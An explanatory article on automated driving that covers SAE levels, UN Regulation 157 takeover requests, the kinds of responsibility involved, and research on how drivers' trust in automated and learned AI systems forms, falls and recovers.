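# Trust, handover of control and responsibility in AI-controlled safety-critical systems

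## What is handed over when a machine takes control?

A safety-critical system is one that can injure or kill people when it fails, such as a car, an airliner or an infusion pump. Software now does part of the work in all of these, and a growing share of that software has learned its behaviour from data. People usually still supervise the software or stand by to take over when it reaches its limits. When someone gets hurt, investigators, courts and the public want to know who should be held responsible. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have studied this arrangement, most often in road vehicles.

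### A motorway journey

A woman joins a motorway, switches on her car's automated driving feature and starts a film on the centre screen. The car steers, keeps its distance and slows for the traffic in front. Twenty minutes later its sensors detect a row of cones across the lane, a layout the feature cannot handle. The film cuts out, a warning lights up on the dashboard and a chime sounds. A few seconds later the seat starts to vibrate. She looks up, works out where the other cars are, takes the wheel and drives through the roadworks herself.

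The journey is invented, but the sequence follows the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a set of approval rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation lists road construction among the "unplanned events" that such a system must be prepared for. When the system detects one, it must alert the driver with a light and with a sound or vibration, intensify the warning within four seconds, and shut off whatever is playing on the car's own screens. It keeps driving in the meantime. Once she takes over, the car may not switch to a lesser form of continuous assistance, so she gets the whole driving task back at once.

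That task has parts, and they can go to different holders. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's classification that regulators and researchers have widely adopted, separates three that matter here:

- Moving the vehicle: steering, accelerating and braking from moment to moment.
- Watching the road: noticing objects and events, recognising them and responding.
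- Being the fallback: taking over the driving, or bringing the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or reaches its limits.

Choosing the destination and departure time falls outside all three. During the film, the woman had handed over the moving and the watching, but she was still the fallback. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct abilities, and the cones show why. A system can drive faultlessly for an hour and then meet a situation it has no way of dealing with.

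### Levels 2, 3 and 4

The well-known levels of driving automation record who holds each part.

| Level | Moving the vehicle | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, on request |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

The levels below these are Level 0, where the driver does everything, and Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed. Level 5 is Level 4 without restrictions on where and when the system can drive.

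The woman's car was at Level 3. At Level 2 she could not have watched the film, and the car might not have warned her about the roadworks. A Level 2 feature reacts to some of what is on the road, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events. The car might have carried on towards the cones, and she would have been responsible for noticing.

At Level 3 the driver may look away, provided she stays what SAE International calls receptive. Its example is a fire alarm, which a person can notice without watching it. She must also respond to a fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, even if no request comes, but she need not notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

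At Level 4 she could have slept, because she would have been a passenger while the feature was running, even in the driver's seat. The car might still have woken her before the roadworks so she could drive the rest of the way, but if she had stayed asleep, it would have brought itself to a safe stop.

SAE International warns against reading its level numbers as grades. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The levels also apply to features rather than whole cars. One vehicle may offer Level 2 on the motorway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in a car park, so its owner has to keep track of a different role for each.

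### The terms of a takeover

A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed it. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must check these limits themselves and prevent their own use outside them. Level 2 features don't have to, so a driver may be able to switch one on where it works badly. The limits are not always exact. For example, a system that needs visible lane lines may get across a short stretch of worn paint by following a map or the car in front, and prompt the driver to take over only if the lines stay missing.

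The takeover request is the signal by which the system asks the driver to resume control. (SAE International calls it a request to intervene, and the United Nations calls it a transition demand.) The time budget is the interval between the request and the point at which the system can no longer cope. Takeover time is how long the driver takes to respond, and it depends on what counts as a response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, measures it to the first deliberate input, typically a turn of the steering wheel beyond two degrees or a press on the brake beyond a tenth of its travel. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study, measures it to the press of a thumb button on the wheel. A person can press a button before understanding what is happening on the road,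 so the two measures are not interchangeable.

Gomaa and colleagues gave their participants time budgets of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. A budget shorter than the driver's takeover time, which has to be measured, is dangerous. Liang and colleagues find that very long budgets also have drawbacks, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

If nobody takes over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state, usually a stop. Under the United Nations regulation, this may ordinarily begin no sooner than ten seconds after the request, or immediately after a severe failure, and braking should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs roughly another 160 to stop at that rate, so it travels more than half a kilometre in total if it has not slowed beforehand. A motorway exit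 is known in advance, so the request must come early enough for the wait and the manoeuvre to finish in time. For unexpected roadworks, the request comes when the system detects them, with whatever distance is left. The system must still be able to stop for a blocked lane, braking hard if necessary.

Systems that run above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for instance to reach a hard shoulder, but the car may stop in its own lane if no better place is within reach. Under SAE International's definitions, a car that can reach a safe stop on only some stretches of its permitted road is still Level 3, not Level 4, because a person has to cover the rest.

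Driver monitoring uses sensors to infer whether the driver is attentive, usually from gaze or hands on the wheel. At Level 3 the driver only has to be available to take over, which demands less than attention. The United Nations regulation requires at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. SAE International regards monitoring as useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, where safe driving still depends on a person who may lapse, and European Union rules exempt fully automated vehicles from it.

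None of these instruments measures trust. Trust is an attitude in which a person expects a system to help them reach their goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system. The two often go together, but a tired driver may leave the system on while doubting it, and a driver who trusts it completely may switch it off because she likes driving. A car's data can show that a driver relied on the system for twenty minutes, but finding out whether she trusted it requires other evidence, starting with asking her.

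### Who is involved, and responsible in what sense

The woman is not the only one involved in her journey. The manufacturer chose the feature's automation level, set its operating conditions and wrote its instructions. A software supplier may have written the code that recognises cones. If the car had been a driverless taxi, a fleet operator would have checked that it was fit to go out, dispatched it, and dealt with the police and emergency services if something went wrong.

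A driverless fleet may also have a remote operator, a title that covers two rather different jobs. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed, but the vehicle still drives itself. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance. There is no obvious reason to judge an assistant's bad advice in the same way as a remote driver's bad driving.

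Neither passengers nor people outside the vehicle, such as other motorists, pedestrians and road workers, have any part in operating it. The people outside also have no say in whether the automated driving feature is on.

If the woman does not look up and the car hits a road worker, "Who is responsible?" could mean any of four things.

Causal responsibility concerns what caused the harm. Software that misread the cones is among the causes of the collision, just as mud on the camera would be. Role responsibility comes with a position. The woman had the job of answering the takeover request, whatever she was doing at the time. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on what a person knew and could have done. She deserves blame if she heard the chime and chose to finish the scene, but not if she had just had a stroke. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation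 or face a penalty, and it may exist without moral fault. Under some laws, the manufacturer would have to compensate the worker for a defective product even if every engineer had taken reasonable care.

The levels describe only one of these, role responsibility. SAE International calls them "technical rather than legal", which fits how they are assigned. The manufacturer sets the level according to what it intended the feature to do, and SAE says no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. A court that treated the level as decisive would therefore let one of the possible defendants decide the case. The level also does not change with what happens on the road. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel with orders to brake if it goes wrong, so the level alone does not show whether a human had a duty to watch.

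"Driver" and "operate" may mean different things in the standard and in a statute. SAE International strongly discourages speaking loosely about who "has control", because lawyers distinguish between control, actual physical control and the ability to control. People who write about handing over control generally mean one or more of the three parts of the task, so it helps to ask which.

Legislators can attach legal consequences to a level. United Nations rules on driver control assistance systems, for example, class these systems as Level 2. The legal force then comes from the rule, and courts still have to establish which feature was running and what each party did. The lane-keeping regulation provides for this with a data recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted.

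### A duty that can outlast the ability

SAE International defines the fallback person at Level 3 as someone qualified and able to drive, and receptive to a takeover request. In the same document, it also says that a user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the fallback. These statements are consistent because the levels describe the role a design expects someone to fill, and a person can neglect a role without losing it. In practice, though, a sleeping user isn't ready to take over.

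The central difficulty in sharing a dangerous task with a machine is that the person who keeps the duty to intervene may lose the ability to do so, and the handover itself can cause that loss. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road even though most of the time nothing requires her to act. At Level 3, the design encourages her to stop watching, but she then has to take over again within seconds. A driver who is awake, with her seat belt on and her eyes open, could satisfy the monitoring system and still not know that a lorry is alongside.

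Monitoring and automatic stopping narrow the gap but do not close it. The United Nations regulation allows up to 30 seconds after the driver's last sign of availability before the system must class her as unavailable. A warning may then run for 15 seconds before the takeover request, and the minimal risk manoeuvre ordinarily starts at least 10 seconds after that. Under these rules, a car could therefore travel for 55 seconds with a sleeping driver before it began to stop, which is about two kilometres at 130 km/h. Nothing would happen on nearly all such stretches, because the car drives itself competently, but the danger is on the rare stretch with roadworks.

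Moving the fallback user out of the car does not necessarily help. The 2021 edition of the SAE standard allows a Level 3 vehicle to have nobody in the driver's seat if a person at a remote desk serves as the fallback. That person must be just as receptive as someone in the car, and has to take over through a wireless link without being able to feel the car pull to one side.

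## How does trust in an automated system form, and when is it misplaced?

The woman who started a film on the motorway expected her car to drive safely and to warn her in time if it could not, but she had no practical way to check this. Few drivers could read the code that recognises cones, and even fewer would learn much from it. People rely on trust when a system is too complex for them to understand fully, as Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review whose definition of trust researchers still use.

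### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A driver might trust a lane-keeping feature because it has kept the car in its lane all month, because she knows it follows painted lines and sees that the paint is fresh, or because she has read in the manual that it is for motorways and she is on one.

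If her trust rests only on the clean record, one lurch towards the barrier removes its whole basis. If she also knows that the feature relies on the painted lines, she can attribute the lurch to worn paint and keep trusting the feature where the paint is good. Research on trust between people similarly suggests that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier.

Trust in an automated system can begin with something like faith in its purpose and come to rest on its performance later, the reverse of how trust often develops between people. In experiments by Muir and Moray, which Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of what an automated system was for had high trust in its purpose before they had seen much of its performance. Car buyers are probably in a similar position, since they read the brochure before they drive the car. Because a machine has no intentions of its own,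 faith in its purpose is faith in the people who designed it.

In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013 to examine why trust varies. They distinguished three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances and on the person's state at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, and it has an initial part, formed before use, and a dynamic part that changes with experience. For example, a driver may be wary of machines in general, trust a particular car's automation after a month, and still switch it off in fog.

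The two schemes fit together. A brochure mostly shapes initial learned trust through information about the system's purpose, while driving shapes dynamic learned trust through information about its performance. Kraus et al. (2019) merged the schemes into one model in *The more you know*, but pointed out that neither had yet been validated empirically.

Some evidence supports the separate layers. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which both the automation's reliability and the person's general propensity to trust predicted how much people trusted the system after 40 trials. A trusting disposition isn't the same as gullibility, though. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be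 better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

### Overtrust and distrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Because capability depends on conditions, a level of trust that is reasonable on a dry motorway can be excessive on a flooded one.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little both cause problems. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

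Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse. It has poor resolution if a large change in capability barely alters it, and poor specificity if it attaches to the whole system instead of to one function at one moment. For example, a car may offer Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 2 at speed. A driver who has learned to look away in jams, and then does so at 110 km/h, is trusting the Level 2 feature as if it were Level 3. In the laboratory, people can make such distinctions. When one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

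Calibration is harder to apply than to define because trust and capability have no common unit. Nobody can say whether a trust score of 5.7 out of 7 on a questionnaire is too high for a car that fails once in 10,000 trips. Ding, Hu and colleagues, in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* (2026), avoid this problem by counting events. They had people drive a simulator with three levels of system reliability and five of task difficulty, and collected 7,200 observations of whether drivers relied on the system or took over. They count over-trust when a driver relies on the system and it fails, and under-trust when a driver takes over although the system would have handled the task.

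This makes the risk easy to calculate. If drivers leave the system in charge 95% of the time and it fails 2% of the time, and the two are independent, 1.9% of cases are overtrust events. However, the definition also includes cases caused by bad luck rather than bad judgement. If someone relies on a system that fails once in 100,000 trips, and it fails on her trip, that is an overtrust event even if her trust was entirely reasonable.

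### Two hundred uneventful trips

Suppose a driver has made 200 trips with an automated feature, nothing has gone wrong, and she concludes that it is safe. How much has she learned about the feature's safety?

If the feature fails dangerously once in 1,000 trips, and each trip carries the same independent risk, the probability of 200 trips without a dangerous failure is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If it fails once in 100,000 trips, the probability is about 99.8%. She should therefore expect 200 trips without a dangerous failure in either case, although one system is a hundred times safer than the other.

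A clean run is about 1.2 times as likely with the safer system (99.8% against 82%). If she first thought she was equally likely to have either system, she should now put the chance that she has the safer one at about 55%. She would need roughly 3,000 clean trips, or more than four years at two trips a day, before the worse system had only a 5% chance of producing such a run. At that rate, the worse system would have about an even chance of failing dangerously in any one year.

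Her evidence is weaker than this, since most of her trips may have been the same commute in decent weather. A driver who has stopped watching the road may also overlook near misses from which she could have learned how reliable the system is.

People therefore cannot use performance, in Lee and See's sense, to calibrate their trust against rare and dangerous failures if the only record they have is their own. They would need pooled records. Ten thousand such drivers make two million trips, in which the worse system would fail about 2,000 times and the better one about 20. The manufacturer or a regulator can see that difference, but the driver has to learn it from them or from understanding how the system works and what its limits are.

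### How trust falls and recovers

When people see automation fail, their trust drops and then usually recovers, both gradually. Lee and Moray modelled this in operators of a simulated plant. A fault's effect was largest immediately and faded exponentially, and their equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Trust recovers after a temporary fault, but a permanent fault keeps lowering it until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

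In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant error, and people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. A system that starts out unreliable and then improves earns less trust than its later performance justifies. One likely reason is that people who switch a system off no longer see how it performs, so they get no new evidence that might change their opinion.

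Kraus et al. looked for the same pattern in cars. In their first experiment, 31 people rode in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while playing Tetris on a tablet, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, signalled and came to a safe stop at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 before the malfunction to 5.06 just after it, then rose to 5.74 after one more uneventful manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as the people who had seen no malfunction.

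Takeover requests also lowered trust, even though a Level 3 system is designed to issue them when it reaches its limits. Trust recovered after the first request, but the second came near the end of the session, and trust was still falling at the last measurement.

In the second experiment, with 47 people, Kraus et al. told some drivers in advance that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and let them practise the emergency stop. These drivers' trust did not fall significantly when the malfunction occurred (5.75 before, 5.67 after), while uninformed drivers' trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning did not noticeably reduce initial trust either. These results are encouraging for manual writers, but only 11 or 12 drivers in each group experienced the malfunction, so a small dip could have gone undetected. The malfunction was also harmless, so the experiment gives no reason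 to expect trust to recover within minutes after a crash.

Average trust ratings hide large differences between people. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people rated their trust in an automated car at each intersection. They typically lost trust sharply once they noticed errors and regained it as the car performed well again, but their initial trust varied widely.

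Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, tested a failure with more danger in it. They recruited 72 volunteers and, after discarding invalid sessions, analysed 50, aged 19 to 39. The simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle at around 60 km/h and normally kept at least seven seconds from a collision. Some minutes into each run, the experimenters cut this margin to 3.5 seconds, so that the car began to tailgate. When the vehicle in front slowed, the driver had to notice and take over. Each participant did this four times, in light and heavy traffic, with and without an on-screen message to brake. After each run, they rated the system out of 7:

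| Average trust score | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| With warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| Without warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The warning made the most difference. Scores for silent failure in heavy traffic were no worse than for silent failure in light traffic, although Correa-Jullian and colleagues single out the heavy-traffic combination as the most damaging. Over the session, the share of participants who said they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%, and the share who thought it safer than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%.

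The paper shows that failures reduce trust, but it does not establish that trust affects safety outcomes, despite its title. Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave reaction times, hard braking and crashes to later work, so we cannot tell from the results whether drivers who trusted the car more took over later or crashed more often. Every participant also met the fault in every run, and no comparison group used a car without it. The fall in trust was hardly a problem in itself, since trusting the car less was a sensible response after it had tailgated in all four runs.

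### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, tracking where they look, and counting how often they intervene. These measures can give different results, and Lee and See's account helps explain why. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if nothing prevents it. Other factors also affect each step, such as workload, time pressure and how good people think they are at doing the task themselves.

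Questionnaires come closest to measuring the attitude, but researchers have to interrupt people to give them or wait until afterwards. Questionnaires also mix trust with other things. The three questions that Correa-Jullian and colleagues averaged into a trust score asked whether participants understood the system, agreed with its decision and found it trustworthy. A driver can understand that a car is tailgating and distrust it for that reason. Their longer questionnaire asked people whether they trusted their own ability to resume control, which measures self-confidence.

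Researchers can track gaze without interrupting the participant. The simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring. However, low attention to monitoring does not reliably indicate high trust. Kraus et al. offered their Tetris players a prize for a high score, so a player who stared at the tablet may have been trying to win the prize.

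Counting interventions records what people did, which is what matters in a crash. But drivers may take over for reasons other than distrust, such as wanting to see how the system reacts or knowing the road well. In one study of a navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in their own route-finding. Instructions can also affect how often people intervene. Correa-Jullian and colleagues told participants that automated mode was preferred, which would discourage some people from taking over however little they trusted it.

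What people say about automation can contradict how they use it. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were then more likely to ignore the automated aids. A driver's behaviour is therefore a better guide than her words to whether she will be ready to take over.

### Can an equation track trust?

A car that could estimate its driver's trust might warn her when that trust grew too high. Wen and Mounir (2025) propose a model for this purpose in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, a paper in SAE International's 2026 series. They represent trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, and update it after each success or failure.

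The basic idea is older, and *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives a simple version. Predicted trust is α / (α + β). Each success by the system adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, usually a larger one, to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's earlier experience with automation.

For the driver with 200 clean trips, suppose for illustration that α and β both start at 100, a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β. Her trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 4,100 / 4,200, or about 0.976. One failure lowers it to 0.965, and she then needs about a hundred more clean trips to recover. The model reproduces the familiar pattern in which failures weigh more than successes. However, after 200 clean trips it gives her the same trust whether her car fails once in 1,000 trips or once in 100,000, because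 she has seen no failures in either case. It also treats all failures the same, whether the car misses a lane marking or hits a lorry.

Guo and Yang tested their version on data from 39 participants, who each completed 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones and reported their trust after every trial. To predict each participant's trust, they used data from the other 38 to set the starting assumptions. The typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found three types of people, whom they named Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), a later study of the same kind of model, again found three types in a sample of about 130 people.

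Wen and Mounir mainly add forgetting and drift. In Guo and Yang's equations, the first trip counts as much as the two-hundredth, so trust becomes harder to change as trips accumulate. If old experience fades, recent events can still change it. Wen and Mounir also include warnings and other cues as inputs, and identify thresholds at which a car should step in, for example with an alert.

They demonstrate this in simulated interactions between driver and automation, and mention no human participants in their abstract. In the simulations, trust climbs too high after repeated successes and drops after failures. But a model that raises trust after every success will show that climb regardless of how real drivers behave. A proper test would compare the model's predictions with what drivers report or do. Guo and Yang made this kind of comparison with drone operators, and Ding and colleagues did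 so for their own model of drivers' decisions to rely on the automation or take over.

Even an accurate model of trust would be only half of a calibration system. Judging whether a driver with a reading of 0.976 trusts the car too much would also require the car's failure rate on that kind of road and in that weather. That rate would have to come from far more driving than any one owner does.

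## Is trusting AI different from trusting conventional automation?

Most early research on trust in automation studied machines that followed rules written by engineers, such as plant controllers and navigation aids. A car that has learned to drive from examples works differently, but it is less clear whether people also trust it differently, because much of the case for a difference rests on argument and few experiments have compared trust in the two kinds of system.

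An altitude hold, one of the simplest functions of an aircraft's autopilot, compares the altitude the pilot has set with the measured altitude and raises or lowers the nose to correct any difference. Its designers can write that rule on one page, calculate how the aircraft will respond to a gust, and list the main conditions in which the rule fails, such as a blocked pressure sensor or too little engine power for a climb.

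A learned driving system turns camera images into steering and braking. Its engineers choose the training examples, the network's structure and the score that training should improve, but nobody writes the rule for how to steer when there is a row of cones ahead. Training produces that rule as a large set of numbers that have no meaning individually. The argument that trust in such a system is something new rests on four claims: nobody specified its behaviour, nobody can list its limits in advance, an update can change it overnight, and it performs so fluently that people credit it with abilities it lacks.

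### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review covering thirty years of research, argues that people can trust traditional automation because rules describe it completely and make it predictable, whereas AI learns from data and sometimes acts in unexpected ways. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar argument, that an AI system may change as it learns and give a different output each time. Both arguments are based on how the systems work, and the healthcare review pooled no data to test them.

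The argument is right about one way trust can go wrong. A driver who knows that her car follows painted lines can blame a lurch on worn paint. If the car uses a learned system instead, she has no such rule to explain the lurch. The cause may be a shadow she will never meet again, or the shape of a bend on her way to work. She has to judge the system by its record, and she can learn little about rare failures from her own 200 trips.

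*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews, held between March and July 2024, with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. One driver described intersections that the car had driven through a hundred times, doing the same thing on 98 of them and then "out of the blue" doing something else. Because of this unpredictability, the driver never fully trusted the system and stayed ready to take over, as Level 2 requires. However, the study had no comparison group of people using older driver assistance, and the researchers found some participants through online communities of Tesla enthusiasts.

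Not all AI systems change continuously as they learn. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Hatherley (2025) distinguishes systems that retrain continuously from those that developers update in discrete steps. The second kind does not change between updates. Its behaviour can still look erratic, because a slight difference in lighting or image noise may be enough to alter the output. The camera images of the intersection differed across the hundred occasions, even though it looked the same to the driver each time.

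It is also unclear how much unpredictability reduces trust. In the older studies that Lee and See reviewed, unpredictable faults reduced trust more than constant ones, but the healthcare review cites research in which people forgave random errors sooner than systematic ones.

### Limits that nobody can list

Kraus et al. could prepare drivers for a malfunction because they knew its cause, glare from white surfaces. The manufacturer of a learned system can state its operating conditions, such as motorways in dry weather, but cannot list every arrangement of cones, lorries and low sun that the system will misread under those conditions. Drivers have to judge the unlisted cases by extrapolating from what they have seen.

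*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites research in which people who watched an AI system do one task often could not predict from it how the system would do on another. One of the Tesla drivers recalled that the car "drove perfectly" in a storm so heavy that a human could barely see through the windscreen. A human who can drive through that storm can certainly drive past a few cones in sunshine, but a learned system might not be able to, because what is hard for software need not match what is hard for people.

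In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn a system's limits. Participants played an online game with an assistant called Marvin, whose mistakes followed a hidden pattern, such as failing on every object that was both blue and square. Players learned the pattern more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin failed every time it applied. If a learned system's failures depend on many features and occur only some of the time those features are present, these results are direct evidence that users will struggle to anticipate them.

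A system with good overall accuracy can still perform poorly in particular conditions. Hatherley points out that a diagnostic system's reliability can differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with one particular disease. Similarly, a fleet's crash rate may be excellent on average but poor on the wet, hilly road where one owner drives every day.

Rule-based systems also had unlisted limits. The healthcare review describes early prescription-checking software that used fixed rules and thresholds and often needed a person to decide when the input was complex or unforeseen. Engineers could work out from the rules how a system would respond to a given input, but they couldn't foresee every input it would receive. With a learned system, even when engineers have thought of a case, they can't work out the response from rules and have to test it.

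### Updates that arrive overnight

Carmakers can now change how a car drives by sending it new software. Bansal and colleagues showed in the same game that even an improvement can cause trouble if it changes which mistakes the system makes.

Players had to label 150 objects as defective or not. Marvin was right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead use a method that was always right but earned nothing. Accepting every answer would also have earned nothing on average, so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin failed.

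Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, a subset of its old mistakes, and their scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These players did worse than people who kept the less accurate version, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

The pay-offs explain how a more accurate assistant could leave people worse off. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn $2.40 over 75 objects at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%. The update was therefore worth at most 15 cents to that player, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single wrong answer.

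However, Marvin had not learned anything. The experimenters wrote its pattern of mistakes and generated the correct answers at random. The game's results therefore apply to any assistant that starts making different mistakes, including one that runs on conventional software.

A second experiment in the same paper bears more directly on machine learning. Bansal and colleagues trained prediction models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and calculated a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also got right. The retrained models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 76% down to 40%, with the lowest for a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Penalising new errors during retraining raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. Programmers who edit a written rule can also break something that used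 to work, but they know which rule they changed.

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the user's side of this problem, where users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system. He imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details and receives one diagnosis, then enters the same details for another patient after an update and receives a different one. The newer diagnosis may not be better, and the doctor cannot tell whether it is. Hatherley relies mainly on work by Bansal and colleagues for evidence that such changes harm decisions.

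One Tesla driver told Mukherjee and colleagues that after each update "you had to restart each trust again." Statistically, that is roughly the right response. A driver needs 3,000 trips without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, but makes only about 180 trips in three months. If an update arrives every three months, she will never make enough trips with any one version, and her earlier trips are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

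Some users do not rebuild their trust from scratch after a system is updated. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes one study in which users often kept their trust after an update had made the system worse, and another in which telling people about an update helped restore their trust after a failure. The second result complicates efforts to calibrate trust, because people cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the fault is gone.

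Software updates also cause problems for researchers. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped recruiting partly because later participants would have been describing different software. Any study of drivers' trust in a particular learned system may be out of date by the time it is published.

### Performance that looks like understanding

Drivers may be wrong to judge a car's awareness of hazards by how smoothly it drives. A person who drives smoothly in traffic has probably also noticed the child on the pavement, but a system can hold its lane perfectly without recognising every hazard. A smooth ride also does not show who is supposed to be watching the road. Mukherjee and colleagues quote guidance from the United States road safety regulator that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to an average driver.

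One interviewed driver thought the system drove "much better than me" because it followed all the rules. Another reported driving perhaps one mile by hand on a 600-mile trip, and a third admitted to falling asleep briefly on the highway. These accounts fit the idea that fluent performance leads to excessive trust, but they can't establish it, since monotony alone could have put the third driver to sleep.

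Drivers may also misplace trust in cars that talk. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers vehicles in which one conversational agent recommends routes, explains hazards and prepares the driver to take over. Months of good route advice might lead a driver to believe the agent when it tells her she can keep reading while the car drives. A pleasant exchange after a bad manoeuvre might also restore her trust before the car's driving has improved. Feng presents the spread of trust from advice to driving as a possibility to investigate, and suggests an experiment that varies the quality of each separately.

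The experimental evidence that humanlike descriptions increase trust in AI is weaker than the warnings about them suggest. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people short pitches for pairs of invented products and asked which of the two they would trust more, or which would give better results. In each pair, one randomly chosen product was described in humanlike language and the other was not. Across all the products, humanlike language made no difference to people's choices.

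There was an exception in the first of the two studies. When the wording implied that a product could think, 54% to 64% of the people who chose it for their own use had seen the humanlike version. For a pair of autonomous vehicles pitched as acting independently, choices split almost evenly, 162 to 152.

Inie and colleagues distinguish humanlike descriptions from humanlike design, such as a voice or a face. They tested only descriptions, and their participants read a few lines about products that did not exist. Their result therefore does not show that giving a car a voice is harmless. The healthcare review reports that voice and tone can raise initial trust and also inflate expectations.

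### What the word "AI" does

The most direct test of whether people trust AI differently is to change only a system's name and keep the rest of its description the same. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two such tests.

In the first study, each of 397 people answered questions about one of ten terms. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex, more humanlike and more competent than "automated system". Such impressions could encourage overtrust, but the term made no significant difference when people compared the system with a human on 13 specific tasks. One task was assessing dangerous situations while driving, where people rated the machine slightly above a human, at about 3.2 on a scale where 3 meant equally good. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the system with a human may have led people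 to treat all the terms as "not a human".

In the second study, 622 people read about a decision at work, either assigning a maintenance job or evaluating an employee. Depending on the version, the decision came from a manager or from a system with one of six names. People trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Trust in "artificial intelligence" did not differ significantly from trust in an "automated system", the most relevant comparison here.

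The label "AI" raised people's opinion of a system in the abstract but did not make them trust its decisions more. However, the participants had only read a paragraph about an office or a factory and had nothing to lose. Someone travelling at 110 km/h in a car sold as self-driving is at physical risk, and a brand name in an advertisement may have a stronger effect than the word "AI" in a questionnaire.

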